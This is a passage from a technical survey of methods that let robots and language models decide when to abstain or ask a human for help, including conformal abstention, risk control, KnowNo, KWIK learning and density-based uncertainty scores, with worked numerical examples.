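Suppose the robot's network and its feature-density score are finished, and there are 99 photographs of doorways that were not used to build either. The robot scores the photographs and sorts the scores. To hand over a share $\alpha = 0.1$ of doorways to the technician, it sets the threshold $\tau$ to the 90th smallest score. In general, with $n$ calibration scores, $\tau$ is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest. The robot acts on a new doorway if its score is at most $\tau$.

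To see why this works, add the new doorway to the 99. Exchangeability makes every order of the 100 scores equally likely, so the new score is equally likely to take any rank. If no two scores are equal, it is at most $\tau$ exactly when it ranks among the lowest 90 of the 100, which has probability 0.90. For other values of $n$ and $\alpha$, rounding up can add a little, and the general statement is

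$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\big(u(x_{n+1}) \le \tau\big) \;<\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1},$$

which in this case puts the probability between 0.90 and 0.91.

This argument uses only the ranks of the scores. Doubling every feature of a network raised all its density scores by about 355, but it would raise a conformal threshold by the same amount and so change no decision. The calibration cases must be kept out of the training data. Because the density is fitted to the training features, training photographs tend to score lower than new ones, and a threshold taken from them would send too many new doorways to the technician.

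The 0.90 is an average over the sets of 99 doorways that someone might have collected, as well as over new doorways. The share of doorways on which the robot acts varies from set to set, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. One robot may therefore ask for help at roughly 7 per cent of doorways and another at roughly 13 per cent.

The score could also be a random number. If the robot draws one for each doorway, the 100 numbers are still exchangeable, and it still acts on 90 per cent of doorways. Suppose its verdicts are wrong at 100 doorways in every 1,000. Three scores that all satisfy the theorem can then lead to different numbers of silent errors. With an ideal score, the robot asks about exactly the 100 doorways where it is wrong and makes no silent errors. With random numbers, it asks about ten of the 100 on average and makes 90 silent errors and 90 needless asks. With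 a score that is high only where the verdict is right, it makes all 100 errors silently.

### Limiting silent errors

The guarantee becomes more useful if it limits errors instead of asks. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a method for this. Let $\lambda$ be a level of caution, where a higher $\lambda$ means a lower threshold and more asks. Each case $i$ has a loss $L_i(\lambda)$ that never rises as $\lambda$ increases, never exceeds some maximum $B$, and is at most $\alpha$ when caution is greatest. From $n$ calibration cases, the method chooses

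$$\hat\lambda = \inf\left\{\lambda:\; \frac{L_1(\lambda)+\dots+L_n(\lambda)+B}{n+1}\le\alpha\right\}.$$

The extra $B$ is the largest possible loss on the new case, used because the actual loss is not yet known. If the cases are exchangeable, the expected loss on the new case is at most $\alpha$.

The proof starts by supposing that the new loss is known. Let $\lambda'$ be the lowest level of caution at which the average of all $n+1$ losses is at most $\alpha$. Since the true new loss is never more than $B$, $\lambda'$ can't be higher than $\hat\lambda$. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its expected loss at $\lambda'$ is that average, which is at most $\alpha$. Moving from $\lambda'$ up to $\hat\lambda$ can't increase the loss. The uncertainty signal matters only in this last step, which requires that more caution never increase the loss. For silent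 errors, every score meets this requirement, even random numbers, because lowering the threshold only turns actions into asks.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, apply this to language models that may reply "I don't know". Their loss is 1 if the model answers and is wrong, and 0 otherwise. With 999 calibration questions and a limit of 5 per cent, the condition is

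$$\frac{\text{answered errors}+1}{1000}\le 0.05,$$

so the threshold may let through at most 49 answered errors. The method picks the least cautious threshold that does so. The probability that the model answers a new question and is wrong is then at most 5 per cent.

A model that always abstains also meets the limit, with a loss of zero. The score determines how often the model must abstain to meet it. If the robot is wrong at a tenth of doorways and scores them at random, it has to ask at half of all doorways to bring its silent errors down to 5 per cent of doorways. With an ideal score, it has to ask at only 5 per cent, all of them doorways it would have misjudged.

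Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues compared how often two scores led Google's Gemini Pro to abstain. One score was the log-probability of the model's answer, which depends heavily on the answer's length. For the other, they sampled ten more answers and had the model estimate how many agreed with the first. They tested both scores on questions about when a person could have gone somewhere, given what witnesses saw. These questions often drew long answers. With 3,200 calibration questions and a 10 per cent limit on errors, the model answered 8.2 per cent of questions wrongly using the agreement score and 8.4 per cent using log-probability. But it abstained on 11.7 per cent of questions using agreement and 21.9 per cent using log-probability. On trivia questions with short answers, the scores did about equally well. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge that no measure of consistency can catch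 an error that the model repeats in every sample.

Small calibration sets make the rule erratic, because the number of errors it permits must be a whole number. With an error limit of 10 per cent and 15 calibration questions, the rule permits no errors, and the model abstained on about half of the test questions. With 20 calibration questions, the rule permits one error, and the model abstained on 12 per cent of the test questions.

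The limit also holds only on average over calibration sets, and a user has just one. To keep the error within 5 per cent for at least 95 per cent of calibration sets, a user can add a safety margin to the observed error. With 999 questions, the margin from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound for averages, is 3.9 percentage points. This permits 11 errors instead of 49, while an exact binomial calculation permits 38. In the experiments, such stricter rules made little difference once the calibration set was large, except for one that used a bound unsuited to yes-or-no losses.

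Grading errors also weaken the guarantee. For the long answers, the language model itself graded each answer against the correct one. In a hand-checked sample of 100, it marked four wrong answers as correct. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues calculate that the true error rate may exceed the measured one by up to 5 percentage points, so a 10 per cent limit on measured errors amounts to a 15 per cent limit on true errors.

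### Correct answers among those given

A robot that acts at one doorway in 20 and is wrong every time still satisfies the 5 per cent limit. Someone who relies on its actions would rather know how often it is right when it acts.

The share of wrong actions among those the robot takes is harder to control. Suppose the robot acts on 100 doorways and misjudges ten. A stricter threshold that removes 20 correct actions and no wrong ones raises the share of errors from 10 per cent to 12.5. One can still express the condition "at most a share $\alpha$ of actions is wrong" as an average loss that must not be positive, where a wrong action has a loss of $1-\alpha$, a right one $-\alpha$, and an ask zero. But asking about a doorway that the robot would have judged correctly now raises the loss, so the last step of the proof fails.

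Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for any limit $\alpha$, some losses that aren't monotone bring the expected loss arbitrarily close to its maximum. Replacing each loss by its highest value at any greater level of caution restores the guarantee, but this is useful only if the loss was already nearly monotone. The problem also affects an older method by Geifman and El-Yaniv, which looks for a suitable threshold by repeatedly halving the range and may fail to find one. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) address losses that aren't monotone.

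Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, approach the same quantity by a different route and state two guarantees. The first concerns participation, the probability that the model answers at all. It is the rank argument again, with a threshold $\tau$ at the chosen quantile of the calibration scores. The second concerns correctness given participation. Of the $n$ calibration answers, let $c$ be correct. A second rank argument, restricted to those $c$, gives a lower bound $1-\beta$ on the probability that a correct answer scores at most $\tau$. Bayes' rule then combines the two:

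$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{answered}) \;\ge\; \frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}}\cdot\frac{c}{n}.$$

With 999 calibration questions and a participation rate of 50 per cent, $\tau$ is the 500th smallest score. If the model gets 600 of the questions right, and 450 of these are among the 500 it would answer, then $1-\beta$ is 450/601, or 0.749, and the bound is $0.749/0.501\times 0.601$, or 0.898. The model's accuracy on those 500 calibration questions is 0.900, so the formula lowers the observed accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

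That margin is too small to cover the random variation between calibration sets. Xu and colleagues write that, by exchangeability, a new answer is correct with probability $c/n$. But exchangeability only makes the two equal on average over all possible calibration sets, while the formula uses the count from one set. If the true accuracy is 60 per cent, about one in six calibration sets of 999 questions will overstate it by more than 1.5 percentage points. The bound $1-\beta$ has the same weakness, because the method takes it from the calibration answers instead of fixing it in advance. In the example, if the true accuracy among answered questions is 90 per cent, about four in ten calibration sets give a "lower bound" above that. A proper guarantee would need a confidence margin like the one Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use. With Hoeffding's inequality at 95 per cent confidence, for instance,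 $c/n$ falls from 0.601 to 0.562 and the bound falls to 0.84, before any correction for $1-\beta$.

On a set of simple factual questions, measured participation and correctness stayed above the stated bounds across a wide range of thresholds. The paper's main experiments average results over many random splits of the data, and such averages can stay above the bounds even if many single splits fall below them.

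Xu and colleagues compute a score from the geometry of the model's internal features. As a language model processes a question, each layer adds an update to the feature vector. For each layer, the method records how much of the update comes from the blocks thought to store factual knowledge, how far the vector turns, and how close it lies to the typical directions for questions that the model answers correctly and incorrectly. It then computes two Mahalanobis distances from these measurements, one to the measurements for correct answers and one to those for wrong answers. A separately trained model combines the two distances with the language model's own confidence.

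The measured accuracy of the answers given averaged 75.0 per cent across six datasets of general knowledge, science, mathematics and common-sense questions, the highest among the methods compared. The method needs many labelled answers. Half of each dataset served as the reference for the distances, 30 per cent trained the final model, and only 10 per cent was left for calibration.

One of the competing methods, ATRMD, is a density-based score built from token-level features. With Google's Gemma model, its AUROC for separating right from wrong answers ranged from 0.41 to 0.69 across six datasets and was worse than chance (below 0.5) on three of them. The geometric score's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.86. Both scores use Mahalanobis distances, but only the geometric score learns from examples of wrong answers. The rank argument would give ATRMD the same participation guarantee on all six datasets.

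### A robot that asks when several plans remain

Conformal methods can also score each possible answer instead of the input as a whole. *Robots That Ask For Help* does this with a method called KnowNo. For example, a user tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and KnowNo adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". KnowNo then gives the model all five as a multiple-choice question and records the probability the model assigns to each letter.

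To calibrate, people label the right option in a set of sample scenarios. Each scenario's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option, and $\hat q$ is a quantile of these scores. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least $1-\hat q$ and acts alone only if exactly one option remains. For example, if $1-\hat q$ is 0.2 and the model gives 0.5 to the plastic bowl and 0.4 to the metal one, both remain, so the robot asks the user to choose.

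By the rank argument, the set contains the right option with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. If the user always picks the right option when the set contains it, the robot can fail only when the set omits it. In that case, if the set holds a single wrong option, the robot makes a silent error. If the set holds several, the user sees that none is right and stops the robot.

The user keeps one calibration set for many tasks, so the method uses a guarantee that holds for 99 per cent of such sets. With 400 labelled scenarios and a target of 85 per cent, this requires calibrating for about 89 per cent. Labelling 400 single-step scenarios took about an hour and a half.

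In a task with several steps, the robot's earlier actions affect what it sees later, so the steps are not exchangeable. The method therefore treats each whole task as one case. A task's score depends on the lowest probability that the model gives to the right option at any step, and the same cut-off applies at every step. Tasks drawn at random from the same source are exchangeable, so the sets for all of a task's steps contain the right options with probability at least $1-\epsilon$.

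In an office kitchen, with a target of 85 per cent, the robot chose a correct plan in 87 per cent of trials and asked for help in 67 per cent. It completed only 76 per cent of tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of plan but not whether the arm can carry it out. With a simpler rule, which adds options until their total probability passes a set level, the robot chose correct plans at the same rate but needed help in 81 per cent of trials. Without help, its plans were right 62 per cent of the time. Another robot sorted toy food over several steps, with a target of 75 per cent. Its plans succeeded 76 per cent of the time, and it needed help in 58 per cent of steps and 92 per cent of trials.

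The kitchen experiment also shows that a poor score can lead to more requests for help. In a test without the physical robot, GPT-3.5 replaced the original language model. It tended to favour the last two answer letters over the first two, whatever the options were. The share of correct plans was still 87 per cent, but the rate of asking for help rose from 67 to 86 per cent. *LBAP* (2024) describes KnowNo as a basic baseline and adds an estimate of whether each action is feasible, so that the model's confidence better matches success.

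### Averages and single inputs

No amount of calibration data can turn average coverage into a guarantee for each input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) starts from the known result that exact guarantees for each input are impossible without assumptions about the distribution, and looks for weaker ones that can be achieved. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) recounts the strict form of this result. If inputs vary continuously, a method that guarantees coverage at every input, whatever the distribution, has to return a trivial answer set. For a robot like the one in the kitchen, that set would contain every option, so the robot would always ask for help.

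A finite calibration set almost never contains the exact input in question. Suppose the robot reaches the right verdict at all 1,000 calibration doorways. That result is consistent with a world where the verdict is right everywhere, but also with one where it is wrong in a tiny region of glass doors that the sample missed. To guarantee being right at every input in both worlds, a method would have to ask for help every time. The earlier frameworks can guarantee soundness at each input because they rule out the second world in advance, for example by assuming a linear function or local generalization.

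A designer can instead require the guarantee to hold within each group, with a separate threshold for glass doors, for example. Each group then needs its own calibration cases. To limit silent errors to 5 per cent, the rule needs at least 19 labelled glass doors, and with exactly 19 it allows no silent errors among them. The robot must also recognise that a door is glass before it decides whether to ask, and this is what it gets wrong. If the groups are not known at decision time, the robot can use the most cautious of the separate thresholds, which Angelopoulos and colleagues prove satisfies all the limits at once. Neither approach helps with a kind of door that nobody thought of when defining the groups.

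### When the inputs change

Abbasi-Yadkori et al. and Xu et al. both took their calibration and test questions from the same dataset, so their experiments show how the methods behave when exchangeability holds. Exchangeability no longer holds when an agent meets novel inputs more often than before.

Suppose the technician calibrates the robot in a building where 1 per cent of doorways are of a novel kind. The robot makes silent errors at 4.5 per cent of familiar doorways and 48 per cent of novel ones. Novel doorways add about 0.5 percentage points to the overall error rate, which is 4.9 per cent, within the 5 per cent limit. The robot then moves to a building where half the doorways are novel. With the same threshold and score, novel doorways now add 24 points, and the overall rate rises to about 26 per cent. Calibration didn't reveal the high error rate at novel doorways because they accounted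 for only about a tenth of the errors it permitted.

Errors at novel doorways would contribute only 2.4 points in the new building if the score caught nine in ten of them. So although the conformal proof does not depend on what the score means, that meaning becomes important once the proof's assumption fails.

The expected silent error can still be bounded if the size of the change is known. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to any event. If the calibration cases are drawn independently from one distribution and the new case from another, the expected silent error is at most $\alpha$ plus this distance. Here the distance is at least 0.49, which allows an error rate of 54 per cent. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a bound for arbitrary sequences of cases, which adds up the distances between each calibration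 case and the new one. With 999 calibration cases, a distance of 0.001 for each makes this bound useless.

**Weighting** repairs the guarantee if the change is known. Let $w(x)$ be the probability density of input $x$ in the new building divided by its density in the old one. For a new input $x$, the method counts each calibration case with its weight and chooses

$$\hat\lambda(x)=\inf\left\{\lambda:\;\frac{\sum_{i} w(x_i)L_i(\lambda)+w(x)B}{\sum_i w(x_i)+w(x)}\le\alpha\right\}.$$

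If ten of the 999 calibration doorways are novel, each novel one has a weight of 50 and each familiar one about 0.5. When the robot meets a novel doorway, the threshold may let through at most four errors at the familiar calibration doorways and none at the novel ones, instead of 49 in total. With only five novel doorways in the calibration set, no threshold would be strict enough, and the robot would have to ask at every novel doorway.

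This repair requires that the right verdict for a given photograph be the same in both buildings, and that the new building contain nothing that was impossible in the old one. It also requires weights, which one can estimate from unlabelled photographs by training a classifier to tell the two buildings apart, but Angelopoulos and colleagues leave the full study of estimated weights to later work. A feature-density score can't replace this estimate, because it captures at best the density in the old building, and the weight also depends on the density in the new one.

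**Adjusting the threshold online** needs no knowledge of the change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive conformal inference under distribution shift*, make the method more cautious after each miss and slightly less cautious after each success. For silent errors, the robot can apply the same idea directly to its threshold. Let $e_t$ be 1 if it acts and is wrong at step $t$, and 0 otherwise, and let

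$$\tau_{t+1}=\tau_t-\eta\,(e_t-\alpha).$$

Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, $\tau$ starts at 1, the step size $\eta$ is 0.01 and $\alpha$ is 0.05. Each silent error lowers $\tau$ by 0.0095, and every other step raises it by 0.0005. When $\tau$ is below zero, the robot always asks and can't make a silent error, so $\tau$ never falls below $-0.0095$. Adding up the changes gives at most $0.05\,T+101$ silent errors in $T$ steps, whatever the inputs. The bound is about 15 per cent of the first 1,000 steps and 6 per cent of the first 10,000.

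The bound allows 106 silent errors in a row at the start if novel doorways get low scores. A larger step size shortens such runs but makes the threshold swing more. A more serious problem is that the robot, like the relaxed KWIK learners, has to find out about the errors it makes when it doesn't ask for help. The proof again doesn't depend on what the score means, so the bound would also hold if the scores were random numbers.

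**Conformal outlier tests** try to detect the novel cases themselves. The test compares the new score with $n$ scores of familiar inputs and computes

$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i:\,u(x_i)\ge u(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

If four of 99 familiar doorways score at least as high as the new one, $p$ is 0.05. The robot asks for help when $p$ is at most $\alpha$. By the rank argument, it asks at a familiar doorway with probability at most $\alpha$, so the test limits false alarms. At $\alpha = 0.05$, it can make 50 needless requests per thousand familiar doorways for as long as it runs. Several of the earlier guarantees require the rate of asking to fall to zero.

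The proof covers only familiar inputs, so it doesn't limit how many novel ones the test misses. That depends entirely on the score. Random scores would catch about 5 per cent of novel inputs, whereas the detector ODIN, at the same false-alarm rate, caught about half of the house numbers. If a glass door has the same features as an open doorway, adding calibration cases won't help the test detect the door.

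## What a feature-density score would have to satisfy

A conformal threshold works with an unmodified feature-density score because the proof of its guarantee uses only the ranks of the scores. The other three frameworks put conditions on the signal itself.

| Framework | What the signal must do | What else the proof assumes | What the proof guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| KWIK learning | Bound the error of every unaided answer, and use up part of a fixed stock of uncertainty with each ask | The true function is in the hypothesis class | With high probability, no answer in the whole run is outside the tolerance; the total number of asks has a fixed limit |
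| Bayesian agents with a mentor | Take account of every world-model or mentor-model that is still probable enough | The true world and the mentor's policy have positive prior weight; the mentor is safe | The agent probably never causes a simple unprecedented event before the mentor has; the rate of asking tends to zero |
| Distance-based asking | Give the distance to the nearest input where the mentor took the proposed action | Local generalization; a known, learnable class of mentor policies | The total regret and the share of steps with an ask both tend to zero |
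| Conformal abstention | Be the same function of the input for calibration cases and new ones | Exchangeability; labelled calibration cases if the limit is on errors | The average rate of acting, or of silent errors, stays within a chosen limit |

A feature-density score records only where each class's training features lie, so it lacks the link to the right answer that the first three rows depend on.

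### High density with no data nearby

Suppose the class "passable" contains equal numbers of wooden and steel doors, with features centered at −5 for wood and 5 for steel, and variance 1 within each group. The DDU recipe fits one Gaussian to the whole class, with mean 0 and variance 26. Its density is highest at 0, even though only about one training picture in 32,000 would fall between −1 and 1. A glass door with feature 0 scores 2.5, while a typical wooden or steel door scores 3.0. Any threshold that lets the robot act at typical wooden and steel doors therefore also lets it act at the glass one.

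A more flexible density can avoid this, so that high density does imply nearby data. A kernel density estimate, for example, puts a small Gaussian bump on every training point and averages the bumps. In two dimensions, a bump with standard deviation 0.1 has a peak of 15.9. If the average at some location is at least 1, at least one bump must be at least 1 there, so a training point lies within 0.24 of that location.

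Nearby data isn't enough for soundness, though. Suppose the training pictures show gaps of every width between 70 and 90 cm, evenly spread. The density is the same across this range whether the robot fits through all of the gaps, only those above 80 cm, or an irregular mix of them. More generally, for any input the mentor hasn't answered and any possible value, some function matches every answer so far and takes that value at that input. No score computed from the inputs alone can rule that function out. We have to assume that the right answer varies slowly, say by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Reusing an answer from 0.24 away then gives an error of at most $0.24L$, a useful bound for a probability if $L$ is 1 but not if $L$ is 10.

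No $L$ helps with inputs whose features coincide, and this does happen. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs much the same features as cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. An ordinary detector has no novel images to train on, but even linear classifiers trained on the features of both familiar and novel images could not separate the two cleanly on the paper's harder test sets.

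### Low density where the answer is known

The opposite error, a high score where the learner's uncertainty is low, leads only to needless asks, but these can use up any budget. After 99 answers at $(1,0)$, the linear learner of Walsh and colleagues has an uncertainty signal of only 0.01 at both $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. Under a Gaussian fitted to points around $(1,0)$ with a standard deviation of 0.1, however, $(-1,0)$ is 20 standard deviations away, so its score is 200 higher than the score at $(1,0)$.

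The gap is wider still for one of the KWIK learners of Li and colleagues, which has to state the distance from each point on a plane to a hidden location, such as a radio beacon. After noise-free answers at two points, the beacon can be in at most two places, mirror images of each other across the line through those points. Both are equally far from every point on that line, so a robot in a straight corridor needs no more answers however far it drives. A robot that asked whenever it was more than a metre from all its earlier questions would ask about a thousand times per kilometre. If the learner leaves the line, a third answer there fixes the beacon's position, and it never asks again.

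A low density can therefore indicate ignorance only if the hypotheses allow nothing to be inferred about distant points. Slow variation meets this condition because an answer at one point puts almost no constraint on points far away, but linearity doesn't, because answers in one region can constrain the function everywhere.

### Standing in for an expected value

The Bayesian agents need a link between the signal and future reward. The agent of Ebtekar and Cohen calls a mentor when the expected value of its best policy is −1 or lower, and nobody can compute this value exactly for a rich class of worlds. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) works out how good a substitute has to be, in a version of the problem with a finite horizon. Returns lie between $-L$ and 1, where $L$ is now the size of the worst loss. Let $b$ limit how far the learned predictor's probabilities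 for whole courses of events can differ from the exact Bayesian ones, whichever policy the agent follows, and let $\zeta$ limit the planning error. The substitute and the exact value then lead to the same decision whenever the exact value differs from the threshold by more than

$$(L+1)\,b+\zeta .$$

With $L = 999$, perfect planning and a threshold of −1, the margin is 1 if $b$ is 0.001. The two rules then agree whenever the exact value is below −2 or above 0, which should cover most steps once the agent expects good rewards. If $b$ is 0.01, the margin is 10, and the rules agree only below −11 because no value can exceed 1. The same argument gives a cautious rule that adds $(L+1)b$ to the threshold and never misses a case where the exact rule would call the mentor. But if $b$ is 0.01, the cautious rule always calls the mentor, because its threshold is 9 and the estimate is always lower.

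To meet the same standard, a feature density would have to estimate expected reward with a known error. A purple door that opens normally and a glass door at the top of a staircase can have equally low densities, but their expected rewards may differ by hundreds.

### A score that stops falling

Researchers disagree about what kind of uncertainty these scores measure. *OCCUQ* (2025), a method for predicting which parts of a three-dimensional scene are occupied, follows DDU and treats low density as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) uses a Mahalanobis distance on the features of a frozen network to estimate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the observation itself. The paper describes this distance as sensitive to blurred or obstructed images but not to gaps in the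 training data.

The effect of more data helps to decide between them. *CUPID* (2026) describes epistemic uncertainty as reducible with more data, and according to *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (2025) it would reach zero with an infinite amount. A density has to integrate to 1 however much data there is, so a score based on it need not fall. If a region of feature space has a volume of 0.01 and receives one input in a thousand, its average density is 0.1 and its score is 2.3. The score is the same after 1,000 inputs, when the region is expected to contain one of them, and after a million, when it is expected to contain 1,000. If the mentor labelled every input in the region, Hoeffding's inequality would give no useful limit on the error of a yes-or-no average after one answer, but would limit it to 0.043 with 95 per cent confidence after 1,000 answers.

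Adding a new kind of input to a small training set raises the density around that input, which is how Mukhoti and colleagues want epistemic uncertainty to behave. But adding other kinds of input later can lower the density again. Suppose 10 of the robot's first 1,000 doorways are glass and the next 9,000 are wooden. The share of glass doorways drops from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, so the density around them falls tenfold and their score rises by 2.3, although the robot still has all ten answers. A proof of an ask budget needs a quantity that changes in only one direction, like the trace in linear regression, but the density can rise and fall indefinitely.

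### Recovering a count from a density

The missing quantity is the number of answers. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, point out that confidence intervals shrink with the inverse square root of this number, which is why most theory of exploration depends on it. In large environments an agent almost never sees exactly the same state twice, so they derive a *pseudo-count* from a density model. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the model gives to a state, and $\rho'$ the probability it would give after seeing that state once more. If both behaved like shares in a tally, they would satisfy

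$$\rho=\frac{\hat N}{\hat n},\qquad \rho'=\frac{\hat N+1}{\hat n+1},$$

and solving for the count gives

$$\hat N=\frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

Two states can have the same density $\rho$ but different pseudo-counts, because the pseudo-count also depends on how much one more sighting would raise the density. For a state that made up one of 1,000 observations, $\rho$ is 0.001 and one more sighting would raise it to about 0.002, so the pseudo-count is 1. For a state that made up 1,000 of a million observations, $\rho$ is again 0.001, but one more sighting would raise it by only about a millionth, so the pseudo-count is 1,000.

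The model must be *learning-positive*, meaning that seeing a state never lowers its probability, and its learning rate must fall in proportion to $1/n$. Bellemare and colleagues give the example of a model with a learning rate of $n^{-2/3}$. It converges to the right probabilities, but at a million observations its pseudo-count for the state above is about 10 instead of 1,000. With a constant learning rate of 0.01, the pseudo-count would stay around 0.1 however often the state occurred. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) also notes that the theory needs a decaying learning rate. A survey, *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), calls pseudo-counts hard to approximate in practice, partly because the density has to be updated strictly online. The DDU recipe instead fits its density once, after training.

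Pseudo-counts can also be computed from features. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a method that rewards an agent in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$, where $\hat N$ is a pseudo-count from a feature-based density. Exploration tolerates errors in this count, since an agent that overestimates it only visits a state less often. But if an agent used the count to decide whether to ask for help, an overestimate would make it stop asking too early.

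Bellemare and colleagues' test on the video game *Freeway*, in which a chicken tries to cross a road, contains a mild case. The chicken stood still for 250,000 frames, walked for the next 250,000, and then repeated both phases. During the second period of standing still, the pseudo-count for reaching the other side rose slightly, even though the chicken never got there in that period, because the two situations look partly alike.

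The wooden and steel doors are a worse case. If we treat the feature line as a row of very small cells and fit the single Gaussian to 1,000 pictures, adding one more picture $s$ standard deviations from the mean would multiply the density there by about $1 + \left(s^2+\tfrac12(s^2-1)^2\right)/1000$. The pseudo-count is the inverse of that fractional increase, which is about 1,000 at the centre of each cluster and about 2,000 in the middle. The conversion makes the signal shrink with data, but the signal shrinks fastest in the middle, where there are no doors.

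### Fixed and vanishing ask rates

With the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores, an agent asks about roughly 5 per cent of inputs similar to those used to set it, for as long as it runs. That is about 50,000 asks per million steps. The participation guarantee of Xu and colleagues is for a constant rate like this, which suits a mentor who has a fixed amount of time each day. A constant rate is incompatible with a limit on the total number of asks, and with a share of asks that tends to zero.

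A fixed rate of asking isn't necessarily higher than a declining one. For two-dimensional inputs, the improved distance-based algorithm asks 100,000 times in a million steps, and its rate falls below 5 per cent only after 64 million steps. Bayesian confidence can grow even more slowly. Ebtekar and Cohen repeat Cohen and Hutter's warning that, under a prior over all programs, confidence that no future reward will be negative may grow more slowly than any computable function. Ebtekar and Cohen's proof relies instead on confidence about the near future, which typically becomes high much earlier.

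Raising the percentile over time, so that the robot asks at step $t$ with probability $1/\sqrt t$, would force the rate down even if the robot had learned nothing. By step one million it would ask only about the top 0.1 per cent of scores, so it would no longer ask about a new kind of door that scored in the top 1 per cent but not the top 0.1. Ebtekar and Cohen's scheduled asks avoid this problem because they are added to a safety trigger whose threshold never changes.

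### What calibration allows

Even with a density score converted into perfectly calibrated error probabilities, a robot with a 1 per cent error rate below the threshold would make about 10,000 silent errors in a million unaided steps. A successful KWIK run contains no answer outside the tolerance.

As with coverage, the stated error rate for a score can be exactly right even if all the errors fall on one kind of input. For example, among inputs that score 12, the robot might misjudge every glass door and nothing else. An adversary who presents only those doors would then make the robot wrong every time.

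The robot's own planning can cause this. If it plans the shortest route through doorways it believes passable, a glass door that it wrongly judges passable can make a route look shorter than it is. The robot will choose such routes more often than it would by chance, so its error rate on the doorways it tries can be far above 1 per cent.

Where an error may be catastrophic, a low average error rate is also hard to establish. For a 95 per cent chance of getting through a million independent steps, the risk per step can be at most about one in 20 million. Confirming a rate that low with 95 per cent confidence would require testing the robot on about 58 million independent cases without an error.

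### A grid that satisfies the conditions

A simple learner shows which conditions are sufficient. It is an illustration, not a published method, and combines two KWIK learners of Li and colleagues, the one for a single unknown probability and the one that splits the inputs into separate problems. Three assumptions go in:

- The feature map is fixed before the robot asks anything, and its features lie in the unit square.
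- The probability that a doorway is passable depends only on its features and changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance.
- Each answer is a yes or a no with that probability, and its random error averages zero whatever came before.

Divide the square into $k$ cells and count the mentor's answers in each. The robot asks if the cell of the new doorway has fewer than $m$ answers. Otherwise it states the average of the first $m$. If each cell may use an equal share of the failure probability $\delta$, Hoeffding's inequality keeps the noise in every cell's average within $\varepsilon$ when

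$$m \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

Cells with a side of 0.1 give $k = 100$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, each cell needs 415 answers. These answers come from other points in the cell, at most 0.14 away, which can add an error of up to $0.14L$. With $L = 1$, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that every probability stated during the run is within 0.24 of the truth. This holds even if the adversary chooses the inputs, because the inequality also covers inputs chosen after seeing earlier answers.

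The ask budget does not require a probability. Each ask adds one to a count that never falls, so there can be at most 41,500 asks, whether the robot takes a million steps or a billion. A robot that asked for help on 5 per cent of inputs would exceed that limit after 830,000 inputs.

With ten features, the same grid has $10^{10}$ cells. Each needs 1,336 answers, or about $1.3\times10^{13}$ in all. The cells' diagonals are also longer, so the error from slow variation rises to $0.32L$. Reducing it to $0.14L$ again would require dividing each axis into 23 parts, for about $4\times10^{13}$ cells. The same growth occurs in the covering argument for distance-based asking.

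### Replacing the count with a density

Now suppose the robot asks when the density in a cell is below 0.5, where the average over the square is 1, and that the mentor has answered every input so far. After 1,000 inputs, a cell with five answers has a density of 0.5, so the robot stops asking there. But five answers limit the noise only to 0.91, so the robot is no longer sound. After a million inputs, a cell with 4,000 answers has a density of 0.4. The robot has almost ten times the answers it needs there, but it keeps asking forever, so it also fails to stay within its budget.

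Both failures come from dividing by the number of inputs, so multiplying by it again should help. Let $n$ be the number of inputs the mentor has answered, $v$ the volume of a cell and $q(z)$ a density fitted to the features of those inputs only. The product $n\,v\,q(z)$ is an estimate of the count. If the robot asks whenever this estimate is below 830, two requirements restore the guarantees:

- Wherever the estimate reaches 830, the cell really contains at least 415 answers. This gives soundness.
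- Wherever the cell contains 1,660 answers, the estimate is at least 830. This limits the asks to 166,000.

The density can thus be wrong by up to a factor of two in either direction, though this quadruples the number of asks. It must stay within that factor everywhere, including where there is no training data. The Gaussian fitted to wooden and steel doors badly violates the first requirement. With 10,000 answers, it implies about 1,560 between −1 and 1, where fewer than one is expected.

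With 100 cells, counting is simpler than fitting a density. Fitting a density would be worthwhile in hundreds of dimensions, where nearly every cell is empty. A proof of the first requirement would then have to show that a smooth fit never indicates answers that don't exist.

### Why the features have to stay fixed

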